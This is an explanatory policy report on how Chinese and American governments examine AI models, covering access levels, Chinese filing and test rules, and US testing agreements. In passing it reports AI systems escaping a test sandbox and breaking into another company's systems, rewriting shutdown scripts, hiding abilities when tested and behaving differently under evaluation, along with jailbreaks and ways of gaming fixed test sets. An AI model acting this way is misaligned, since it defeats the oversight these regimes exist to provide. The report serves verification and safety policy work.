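# Chinese and American government access to AI models at home, and what each could offer or demand from the other

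## What it means for a government to have access to a model

Model access is what an examiner is allowed to see of an artificial intelligence (AI) model or do with it, from asking it questions to inspecting the numbers that make it up. Governments seek access because the most capable models can assist with hacking or with the development of biological and chemical weapons, and because most of the evidence about a model otherwise stays with the company that built it. China and the United States, home to the leading developers, get this access in different ways. A Chinese provider must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and pass a security assessment before it offers its own generative model to the public, whereas American developers let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, examine models under voluntary agreements. The two governments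 also talk to each other about AI, and the access each has at home may predict what it could credibly offer the other or demand from it. Whether it does depends a good deal on what "access" means.

### Models, weights and safeguards

The models discussed here are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. During training, a developer feeds the network enormous amounts of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the output. Because the model's abilities come from training, not hand-written instructions, developers and governments have to test the model to find out what it can do. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's help. Some companies, including several Chinese ones, publish their weights for download. The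 *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can recall these open-weight models after release, and that users can remove their safeguards more easily. Other companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model's answers.

A frontier model is, roughly, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written by a group drawn mostly from Beijing institutions, defines the frontier by capability and sets no threshold for model size or training compute. American policy uses a much narrower term. Under Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a "covered frontier model" is one that the director of the National Security Agency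 finds to exceed a classified threshold of hacking ability. A model might therefore be at the frontier in the ordinary sense but fall outside the American category, and an outsider could not tell because the threshold is secret.

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from causing harm. Developers build some safeguards into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests, and place others around the model, such as filters that screen questions and answers. Bengio and colleagues accordingly distinguish a model from a system: GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines models with a chat window, filters and web access. If ChatGPT gives no useful answer to a question about nerve agents, the model may lack the knowledge, it may have been trained to refuse, or a filter may have blocked the question or the answer. An examiner would therefore ideally remove the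 safeguards to test what the model can do, but has to leave them on to test whether they work.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

With black-box access, an examiner sees only a model's inputs and outputs. The examiner might ask the model several hundred questions about making a pathogen and count the usable answers. Most outside testing is still of this kind, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, arguing that it yields concrete evidence about the particular system, works whatever the system's design, and carries fewer risks than deeper access.

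*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the classic statement of the limits of questioning a model. A model accepts so many possible inputs that an examiner can try only a tiny share of them and has to guess which ones matter. Questioning can therefore reveal failures but can't rule them out. The examiner also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it, and a developer that knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds a problem that matters to governments in particular. Checks on a company's public products reveal nothing about uses that the public never sees, such as a large disinformation operation, and little about how the developer trained the model.

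*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how much an examiner loses by seeing only a model's outputs. In one experiment, the researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers (programs that sort inputs into two groups) and simulated a dishonest developer, who sometimes answered the examiner's query with the model's response to a different input. An automated examiner that saw only the final answers detected the swaps no better than chance, however many queries it made or how much computing capacity it had. It did better when it could see the classifier's raw scores, and better still when it could see the internal layers. In another experiment, the task was to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups of people. Extra queries helped far more than access to the model's internals, because the outputs already held most of the needed information.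 These classifiers had only five input features, so the figures won't carry over to a frontier system, but the depth of access that is useful will probably still depend on the question the examiner is asking.

Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, or a version without its safeguards. For example, testers might get a copy that has not been trained to refuse, so that a poor answer about nerve agents is better evidence of poor knowledge. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), from Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, gives another example. Some models generate reasoning text before they answer, and this text sometimes includes a remark that the situation looks like a test, a sign of "evaluation awareness". Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning text of OpenAI's model o3 to see whether such remarks affected its behaviour.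 When they removed the remarks, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted remarks, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A tester who can only send questions and read replies cannot run this experiment, and may judge the model too favourably.

White-box access covers a model's weights and everything that happens inside the network as it runs. An examiner can then read the internal activity behind an answer, alter that activity, or retrain the model to bring out dormant abilities. Apollo cites Anthropic's work on its own model, Mythos Preview, as an example. Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness in the model's reasoning text at a rate of 0.8%. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, it estimated the rate of unspoken evaluation awareness at 6.5%.

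Even so, deeper access does not guarantee a right answer. Goyal and colleagues also tested lie detection on four large language models, using a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Seeing a single internal layer raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. An examiner with one layer and 100 sample conversations did slightly better (0.92) than one with 3,000 conversations and no internals (0.90). But the average score with full access and all the data dropped from 0.99 to 0.67 when the detector had not been trained on that kind of lie. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team to identify which of five models hid their true abilities. The team judged one model correctly by questioning the models and probing their internals, and two once it could also retrain them.

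Developers have reasons to resist giving examiners deep access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that an examiner with such access could learn trade secrets, reconstruct parts of the model or, at worst, steal it. Casper and colleagues describe a partial solution they call "de facto" white-box access, in which the examiner runs any analysis through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They concede that nobody has yet worked out how to make such interfaces comprehensive, flexible and secure at once.

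Writers define these levels differently. Charnock and colleagues count a safeguard-free copy as black-box access because the examiner still only submits questions and reads the answers. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" only for access to a deployed system's logs and instructions without any of the model's internals. For comparing governments, it makes more sense to count the safeguard-free copy as grey-box access, because the developer has to hand over something it never gives to the public.

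Access to documents is a separate category. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for training data, source code, internal test results and similar material, which help an examiner decide where to look. A Chinese algorithm filing, in which a provider reports an algorithm's purpose and safeguards to the CAC, falls largely into this category. The World Internet Conference proposes that countries coordinate verification at three levels: first a review of commitments and compliance records, then tests of how a model behaves, and then technical methods such as privacy-preserving audits, which it lists as something to explore.

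### Five properties of access

Government access to a model can vary independently in at least five respects: its legal basis, the models it covers, its timing, its depth, and what the government may do with the findings. Executive Order 14409, for example, which the White House issued on June 2, 2026, settles some of these and leaves others open.

The American framework is voluntary, while China's measures are binding regulations. The American order directs agencies to design a framework that developers may join, and it bars reading that section as authority for compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The framework applies to models above the secret hacking threshold, while coverage under the Chinese rules depends mainly on a service's capacity to shape public opinion, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026). Neither test measures how dangerous a model is in general.

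Timing covers both when an examination starts and how long it lasts. The order provides for up to 30 days of access before a developer plans to release a covered model to other trusted partners, which is generous by the industry's standards. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, while the European Union's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most models. Testers in a hurry rely on existing tests because they have no time to build new ones or repeat those that went wrong. But if testing starts early, the developer may go on changing the model until release, and the public version may differ from the one the testers saw.

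The order does not specify whether "access" means submitting questions to the model or having its weights, so thirty days of either would satisfy it. It says more about the last property, the use of findings, making access subject to confidentiality, intellectual-property, use and nondisclosure requirements. Such terms determine who may read a test result, whether anyone may publish it, and whether it can delay a release. They matter a great deal to any foreign government hoping to see the same result.

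An incident in 2026 shows that access can have some of these properties and lack others. Autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked from seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. Although they worked on site, they could not query the main model involved, so they lacked even black-box access to it.

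### Access in use and power in reserve

A government's access to its developers' AI models consists of exercised access, which is what it examines today, and latent power, which is what it could compel under existing law but does not routinely ask for. A tax office has both. It reads the return that every taxpayer files, and it can also demand receipts and bank statements, though most taxpayers never receive such a demand. A description of the tax office's access, or of a government's access to AI models, would be misleading if it left out either part.

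The American order sets up a voluntary testing framework, but its closing provisions preserve whatever authority federal agencies already have by law. Some of that authority has proved broader than many would have guessed. In 2026 the United States used export controls to restrict access to a running AI model. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) reports that legal commentators regarded this as the first enforcement of such controls against the use of a model, rather than against shipments of chips or transfers of weights. The episode doesn't establish that Washington could compel an inspection, which would require a different power from cutting off access, but it does suggest that a government's usual practice is a poor guide to the limits of its powers. Unused powers are also harder to assess from abroad, because until officials use them nobody quite knows how quickly they could act or whether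 they have the staff to understand what they obtained.

### What a rival might ask for

A rival government would want access to check a promise, for example that a model lacks a certain hacking ability or that its safeguards work, because outsiders cannot easily verify such claims from a company's own statements. Without a check, a country that restrained its developers might weaken its own industry and still face the same dangers from abroad.

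An offer of access is credible if the other side has good reason to think that the government can deliver it, and a demand is credible if the other side has reason to take it seriously. Three claims connect these to access at home:

- The upper-limit claim: a government cannot credibly offer a rival more access than it holds itself.
- The head-start claim: access that a government already holds at home is easier to extend to a foreign government than access it would first have to create.
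- The consistency claim: a government cannot credibly demand from a rival what it does not require of its own developers.

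## What Chinese developers must show their government

The Chinese government gets most of its access to its developers' models under one regulation, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the CAC and six other central bodies issued in July 2023. AGORA's English version has 24 short articles, and only Articles 17 and 19 deal directly with what a developer must show officials. A technical standard and the CAC's administrative practice supply most of the detail.

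### Which services the rules cover

Article 2 applies the Measures to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, including services run by foreign companies. Article 22 also counts a company that sells access through an API as a provider, so a developer can't avoid the rules by having another firm run the chat app.

The duty to file is narrower, because Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing only for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Earlier Chinese internet rules use this phrase for forums, chat groups, live streams and other places where people can air opinions or organise. The April 2023 draft would have made every provider apply for a security assessment before offering a generative service to the public (Library of Congress, 2023). The final text exempts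 some public services, but officials seem to read the phrase broadly, since well over a thousand services have filed.

Article 2 also contains the most important exemption, which lets companies, universities and research institutes develop and use generative AI outside the Measures as long as they don't offer it to the mainland public. Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023), a law firm's reading of the text, concluded that products for businesses, security tools and scientific research may all be exempt. A developer can therefore train a model, test it and use it in its own research without filing anything. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 came out of a testing environment. If a Chinese company had been running a similar test on an unreleased model, the Measures would not have required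 it to show the model to anyone beforehand.

The Measures are harder to apply to open-weight models, because they regulate services and do not mention publishing weights. A company that builds a public chatbot on downloaded weights plainly provides a service. The text is less clear about whether a developer provides one merely by posting the weights, though large developers usually also run a public chatbot and have to file for that. Exporting the technology is a separate issue, and Beijing proposed controls on it in October 2026, as ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) describes.

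### The algorithm filing

The older of the two filings predates ChatGPT. In *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey of Chinese AI rules, the Han Kun lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026) trace it to rules of March 2022 on recommendation algorithms, which choose what appears in a news feed, a video app or search results. Rules of January 2023 on "deep synthesis", meaning machine-generated text, sound, images and virtual people, extended the filing requirement to generative services. They also extended it to companies that supply the technology behind someone else's service, if that service can sway opinion or mobilise people.

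The provider fills in an online form with its name, the type of service, the field of application and the type of algorithm. It attaches its own assessment of the algorithm and a description for the public. Under the 2022 rules, it has ten working days after the service starts to file. Officials receive a description of the program, and nobody has to run the program to complete the filing. The CAC learns who operates an algorithm and what the operator claims to have done about its risks, which helps a regulator map an industry, but it learns very little about what a large language model can do.

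### The generative AI filing

The second filing is more demanding, and Article 17 doesn't mention it by name. The CAC runs it as a separate review and cites the Measures as the basis. The main document is a report on a security assessment, which the provider prepares under TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), published by the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260. (Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so some translations may say "safety assessment".) The provider can do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. The report must mark every requirement on training data, the model, safeguards and testing materials as met, not met or not applicable, with supporting evidence. If the company assesses itself, its legal representative, the manager in charge of the assessment and the manager in charge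 of legal affairs must all sign.

Along with the report, applicants typically submit the test questions, the list of blocked keywords, the rules for workers who label training data, the user agreement, and an account that officials can use to question the model themselves. The Measures list none of these. The cyberspace office in the company's province first checks the papers and tries out the service, and the CAC in Beijing then makes the final decision.

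Reviews have become faster. In February 2026 Beijing's cyberspace office said its reviews took two months on average, helped by one-to-one guidance for applicants, according to gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). By then 216 models had completed the process in Beijing, more than in any other city or province.

The Measures do not set out a procedure for refusing a generative AI filing, a deadline for the decision or a route of appeal. An applicant that falls short can correct the fault and try again, but it has no filing number in the meantime. If it runs the service anyway, Article 21 lets regulators apply the penalties in the cybersecurity, data and privacy laws. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, order a correction and, if the provider refuses or the case is serious, suspend the service. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊*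 (2026), a law firm's monthly bulletin, reports that the first phase of a CAC campaign dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, but the total does not separate unfiled services from other violations.

### The lighter registration, and the totals

A company that builds an application on another company's filed model registers with the local cyberspace office instead of going through the national review. TC260-003 requires anyone who builds on a third party's foundation model to choose one that has completed a filing. The application must show users the model's name and its filing or registration number.

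In the first ten months of 2026, the list of filed services grew by about two thirds and the list of registered applications more than doubled. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filed services and 435 registered applications at the end of 2025. Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives totals of 988 and 598 as of 30 June 2026. The latest official notice, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives 1,245 and 955 as of 31 October.

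These are counts of services, and a service may be a small model running on a phone. They don't show the refusal rate, because the notices list only successful applications. But they give some idea of how much attention each model gets. The CAC completed 133 filings in September and October, more than two a day including weekends and the October holiday. Provincial offices share the work, but staff moving at that pace can't be studying each model the way Apollo studied o3.

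### What the security assessment measures

TC260-003 lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group, violations of "socialist core values", has eight entries, including subversion of state power, separatism, terrorism, obscenity and false information. The second has nine, all concerning discrimination. The other three groups cover commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, violations of personal rights such as defamation, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. The provider must write questions on all 31 risks, draw random samples and reach set pass marks.

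| What the provider checks | What it must prepare | Smallest sample | Result required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | No separate test material | 4,000 items | At least 96% free of the 31 risks |
| Training data, screened by software | 10,000 keywords, plus classifiers | 10% of all the data | At least 98% free of the 31 risks |
| The model's answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions for each of three methods | At least 90% acceptable under each method |
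| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The three methods for judging answers are human reading, keyword matching and classification by another model. They are applied to the model's output before any further processing, so its trained refusals help it pass but outside filters don't. There are also checks before training. If more than 5% of the material from a source is illegal or "unhealthy", the provider may not train on any of it.

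A company can't pass by making its model refuse everything, because the model is also tested on questions it should answer. These must include questions about China's political system, beliefs, culture, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A chatbot that changes the subject whenever a user mentions Chinese history would fail, because the standard requires an acceptable answer.

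The minimum question bank has 2,000 questions and gives the most weight to politics and discrimination. The standard sets a minimum of 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in these first two groups (850 in total) and 20 on each of the other 14 risks (280 in total). The remaining 870 can be on any of the risks.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded TC260-003 in November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than mandatory. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), the May 2024 draft for comment, kept the same sample sizes and pass marks but moved them from the main text to an appendix labelled "for reference". It also called for test questions covering every kind of output the model produces, including images, audio and video. Even a recommended standard carries a good deal of weight here. Under TC260-003, providers are to follow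 its assessment method when they file, and regulators can use it as a reference for judging the result, so an applicant would need a good reason to use another method.

### A model that fails for being too careful

Suppose a company wants to launch a chatbot. It tests the chatbot's answers by three methods, drawing 1,000 questions from its bank of 2,000 for each. Human readers accept 940 of the answers, the keyword check passes 965 and the classifier passes 925, so the chatbot meets the minimum of 900 each time. It also refuses 291 of 300 questions that it should refuse, where the minimum is 285. But it fails because it refuses 24 of 300 questions that it should answer, mostly harmless ones about history, and the limit is 15.

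The company retrains the chatbot to refuse less often. It then refuses only 12 of the harmless questions, but it refuses 282 of the bad ones, three too few. After another round of retraining, it refuses 13 harmless questions and 288 bad ones, and passes both tests. If the training data and everything else conform, the report can conclude that the service fully meets the requirements.

The company might instead have submitted the first version. It would have had to report one requirement as unmet, explain why and describe a plan to fix it, and the overall conclusion would have been "partially met". TC260-003 sets clear pass marks, but it does not require the regulator to reject an application that misses one, so officials decide the consequence.

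The tests are easier to pass than they look from the numbers, partly because the pass mark for answers applies to the whole sample, not to each risk. If 50 of the 2,000 questions in the bank concern terrorism, a random half of the bank will contain about 25 of them. A model could get all 25 wrong and still score 97.5% if it answered every other question correctly.

A model slightly below the standard can also pass by chance. If it would refuse 94% of all the questions it should refuse, it would still reach the required 285 refusals about 28% of the time on 300 questions drawn at random from a very large bank. TC260-003 has no rule against drawing again after a bad result, and with three draws the chance of at least one pass is above 60%.

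A more basic weakness is that the company writes the questions itself, so it can train the model on them. Casper and colleagues identified this problem in black-box testing generally. The test account partly remedies it, because officials can ask questions that the company has never seen, but they can only question the finished service with its filters on. The routine review therefore gives officials black-box access and a large file of documents.

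### How far the assessment tests dangerous abilities

The general provisions of TC260-003 mention the risks that most worry people who study frontier models. Providers should be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and should pay attention to the use of AI for writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. But none of these is named among the 31 risks, so providers don't have to write any questions specifically about them, and no pass mark depends on them. The draft of the successor standard left out the passage on these risks.

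The list arguably covers some of this ground indirectly. Instructions for a nerve agent might count as a danger to national security, as promotion of terrorism or as "other content prohibited by laws". A conscientious company could include such questions, and an official with a test account could ask them. But the scoring would suit them badly, because a model can answer 15 of 300 forbidden questions and still pass. That may be tolerable for insults or rumours, where each bad answer does a little harm, but a single complete answer about a pathogen could do more harm than all the others together.

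The tests are also unsuited to this purpose because they check the model's safeguards rather than what it could do for someone who bypassed them. Neither the Measures nor TC260-003 requires a provider to supply a copy that has not been trained to refuse requests, or to give the model long practical tasks such as breaking into a test network.

The companies' public disclosures do not fill the gap. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and that only nine had a result available by launch. Companies may have run tests privately, and the CAC holds unpublished assessment reports, so the government probably knows more than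 this count suggests about what Chinese models will and won't say. The filing rules give much less reason to think it has good measurements of the models' ability to hack or to help with weapons.

The state has started work on broader testing. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported in July that the authorities were building a safety benchmark for large models, with data leaks and hallucinations among the concerns. A common benchmark would at least address the problem of companies setting their own test questions.

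### Frontier-risk frameworks and the standards of late 2026

Chinese official thinking about AI risk now goes well beyond the 2024 list. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, prepared under the CAC's guidance and published in September 2026, warns that models are beginning to speed up their own improvement and that the process may become too fast for humans to control. It describes models that rewrite shutdown scripts to keep working, do worse on purpose when they detect a test, and break out of a test environment into real systems. It also discusses autonomous cyberattacks at some length. An official who took these passages seriously would want much deeper access than a test account, since a model that can recognise a test may also behave well only while it is being inspected.

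The framework does not create that access. Its stated aim is to build a practical consensus on managing AI risk, and its principles include studying common guidelines for catastrophic risks. A developer would not break the law merely by ignoring the framework.

Some of the more specific work comes from outside government departments. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, jointly publish the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, now in version 2.0. In late November 2026, Concordia reported an evaluation in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (2026), it did so 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. Testing only the guarded version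 would have underestimated the tendency by about a factor of three.

About a week later, on 3 December, DeepSeek published a policy on systemic risk that refers to the framework's red lines. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) lists the policy's four areas of concern as cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek sorts its own unreleased models into three risk tiers. According to ChinaTechNews, a model needs one approval for online use and another before the company publishes its weights. The policy therefore applies to models before release, when the Measures do not, and addresses dangers that the security assessment barely covers. But it is a company policy that DeepSeek could change.

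Few of the standards and announcements from November 2026 are binding yet. An industry standard on AI risk management, YD/T 7173-2026, came into effect on 1 November. 宋 (2026), in *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度*, reports that under the standard, companies should grade their risks on four levels and have an independent party verify how their systems run. The industry ministry approved it, but the "T" in its number again means "recommended". Its example of a severe risk is damage to an organisation, such as a halt in a key business, a leak of critical data or the collapse of its reputation. A company could therefore follow the standard closely without checking whether its model helps people make weapons.

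Two days later the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, announced its AI plans for the current five-year plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030. 周 (2026) describes them in *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险*. The agency said China would speed up a comprehensive AI law and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. It also promised regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can experiment under supervision, and said it would push developers to disclose risks and report incidents and vulnerabilities voluntarily. China still had no national law devoted to AI the next day, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) pointed out.

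If the promised standards cover the whole life cycle and a law makes them compulsory, the exemption for unreleased models could shrink or disappear. That would change the government's access more than new filings would. The market regulator's announcement of 24 November matters less here. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) mentions a guideline on risks such as deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models, but the guideline is a proposed international standard and gives Chinese officials no new inspection rights.

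For now, the binding requirements are the Measures, the older rules on algorithms and deep synthesis, and the general laws behind them. TC260-003 and its successor are nearly binding in practice because applicants need a filing number. Developers face no comparable pressure to follow the frontier-risk work.

### Powers in reserve

Article 19 of the Measures gives regulators broader powers than they ordinarily use in a filing. When an authority inspects a generative AI service, the provider must explain the sources and types of its training data, the rules for labelling the data, and how its algorithms work. It must also provide "necessary technical, data, and other supports and assistance". Officials who learn trade secrets in an assessment or inspection must keep them confidential and may not pass them on unlawfully.

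The article does not mention model weights or source code. A regulator could argue that both fall under "necessary assistance", particularly if it suspected that a company's explanation was false. The company could answer that the article requires it to explain its algorithms, not hand them over. Its case would be stronger if the model had never been offered to the public, because the exemption in Article 2 would then apply to inspections as well.

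China's security laws do not contain that exemption. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical support to the police and the state security agencies when those agencies are protecting national security or investigating crimes. The legislature amended it in October 2025, and the version in force since 1 January 2026 has a clause on promoting AI safety and development, as Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2025) reports. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when the same agencies need data for the same purposes, subject to what the law calls strict approval procedures. It defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form, which seems to include a file of model weights.

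The National Intelligence Law of 2017 goes further, requiring organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law. With approval, intelligence officers may question people and examine or take relevant files, materials and objects. Together, these laws would very probably allow Beijing to get the weights of any model, released or not, that a company holds on Chinese territory.

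This is not equivalent to having the weights already. The broadest powers belong to the police and the intelligence services, whose purposes are investigation and espionage, while the CAC's reviewers handle the filings. A file of weights is also of little use without the computing power to run the model and specialists who know how to study it. Outsiders can't easily establish whether any agency has demanded weights or source code from an AI developer, since an intelligence service would have every reason to keep such a demand secret.

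Chinese officials can examine many leading Chinese models without asking the developer for anything, because the weights are public. DeepSeek, for example, releases its weights, mostly under a licence that permits almost any use. Downloading them gives officials white-box access to the model, but it doesn't give them the training data, the company's own test results, or any model the company has not yet released.

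## What American developers agree to show their government

American officials have tested unreleased models since 2024, at a stage when Chinese filing rules do not require developers to show anything. No federal statute requires developers to give government testers access to their models, so this testing depends on voluntary agreements with a few companies, an executive order and a framework that the White House has kept private. The government also has some powers to compel developers, and in June 2026 it used one against Anthropic with almost no warning.

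### The agreements with five developers

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these gave NIST access to "major new models from each company prior to and following their public release". The agreements did not provide for any public account of the testing and did not cover the other frontier companies.

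The institute survived the change of administration in January 2025 but got a new name and a somewhat different job. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that it would pay more attention to AI's commercial potential while still evaluating safety and vulnerabilities. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, President Trump ordered the executive branch on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It has done nearly all of its testing so far under the older names.

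On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more companies, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, says the earlier partnerships were renegotiated to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, but does not explain what changed. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a Commerce spokesperson calls the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships "ongoing" and says they rest on updated memoranda of understanding.

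A memorandum of understanding is usually a statement of intent, so a company could probably leave without breaking any law. Outsiders know little about the terms. In August 2026 Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to ask the Commerce Secretary why CAISI had reportedly removed documentation of its testing agreements. The May announcement did not include Meta or Nvidia, which both develop advanced models.

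### What the testers receive

CAISI evaluates models before and after release, and some it has tested remain unreleased. According to NIST, developers "frequently" give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. This is grey-box access, which a Chinese official with a test account does not have.

The agreements also support testing in classified settings. Some of the most important questions, such as those about nuclear weapons, are secret, so officials can't type them into a company's ordinary servers. Specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. The CAC's reviewers may have similar help from other ministries, but the filing rules don't provide for it.

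The announcement does not mention weights, the model's internal activity, training data or source code. It does mention "targeted research" alongside the evaluations, which could cover almost anything the two sides agree on. A company may well have shown CAISI more than a copy of its model without safeguards, but there is no public basis for assuming white-box access. Unless a developer volunteers that access, the government may be unable to run the experiments that most need it, such as reading a model's internal activity for signs that it has noticed a test.

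By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements, while the CAC recently completed more than two filings a day. The figures aren't directly comparable, because CAISI may have counted several evaluations of one model and a Chinese filing may concern a small chatbot. They still reflect a difference in approach, since the Chinese system examines every service within its scope in the same way, while the American one spends much longer on a few models.

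CAISI does this with little money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart spends. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lasted four days as director in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In the autumn, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could bias its findings, though others think it might bring the center more influence and perhaps more funding.

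### What the published tests found

Only a few of the results on American models are public. The first two reports date from late 2024, when the institute and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The American testers gave o1 a set of 40 public hacking challenges, which require a model to find and exploit a weakness in a program or a cipher. It solved 45% of them, compared with 35% for the best of the earlier models.

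That is 18 challenges against 14. Three of the 18, all in cryptography, were challenges that no comparison model had solved, which suggests a real improvement. But the sample is small, and a model that would solve 45% of all such challenges could easily score between 30% and 60% on a random 40. The challenges were also public, so solutions to some may have been in the training data.

The testers tried publicly known "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round a model's refusals, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In most cases the prompts defeated the model's built-in safeguards. A model with this weakness could still do well on the Chinese test of 300 forbidden questions, because TC260-003 does not require the provider to disguise them.

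In 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and found two previously unknown security flaws. Combined with an attack on the model itself, they let an intruder take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of being told. CAISI needed no legal power because the company wanted the flaws fixed as much as the government did. Developers are less certain to cooperate when a finding would delay a profitable release.

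The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June 2026 that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented a new executive order. The article, summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relied on unnamed sources and linked the instruction to fears that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing its results within the government.

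Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June, asking them to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers and noted that the center had publicly compared Chinese models with American ones. Despite the halt, a joint British and American assessment of a Chinese model appeared in July. But in November the Associated Press described the center as having stopped publishing its research. The government may therefore know a good deal about American models that Congress, allies and other developers don't.

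### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

The order that prompted these limits creates a second channel for access, separate from CAISI's agreements. Section 3 of the Federal Register text gave the work to the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). They had 60 days, until 1 August 2026. The Commerce Department has only a consultative role, through the director of NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI. According to Gizmodo's summary, some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

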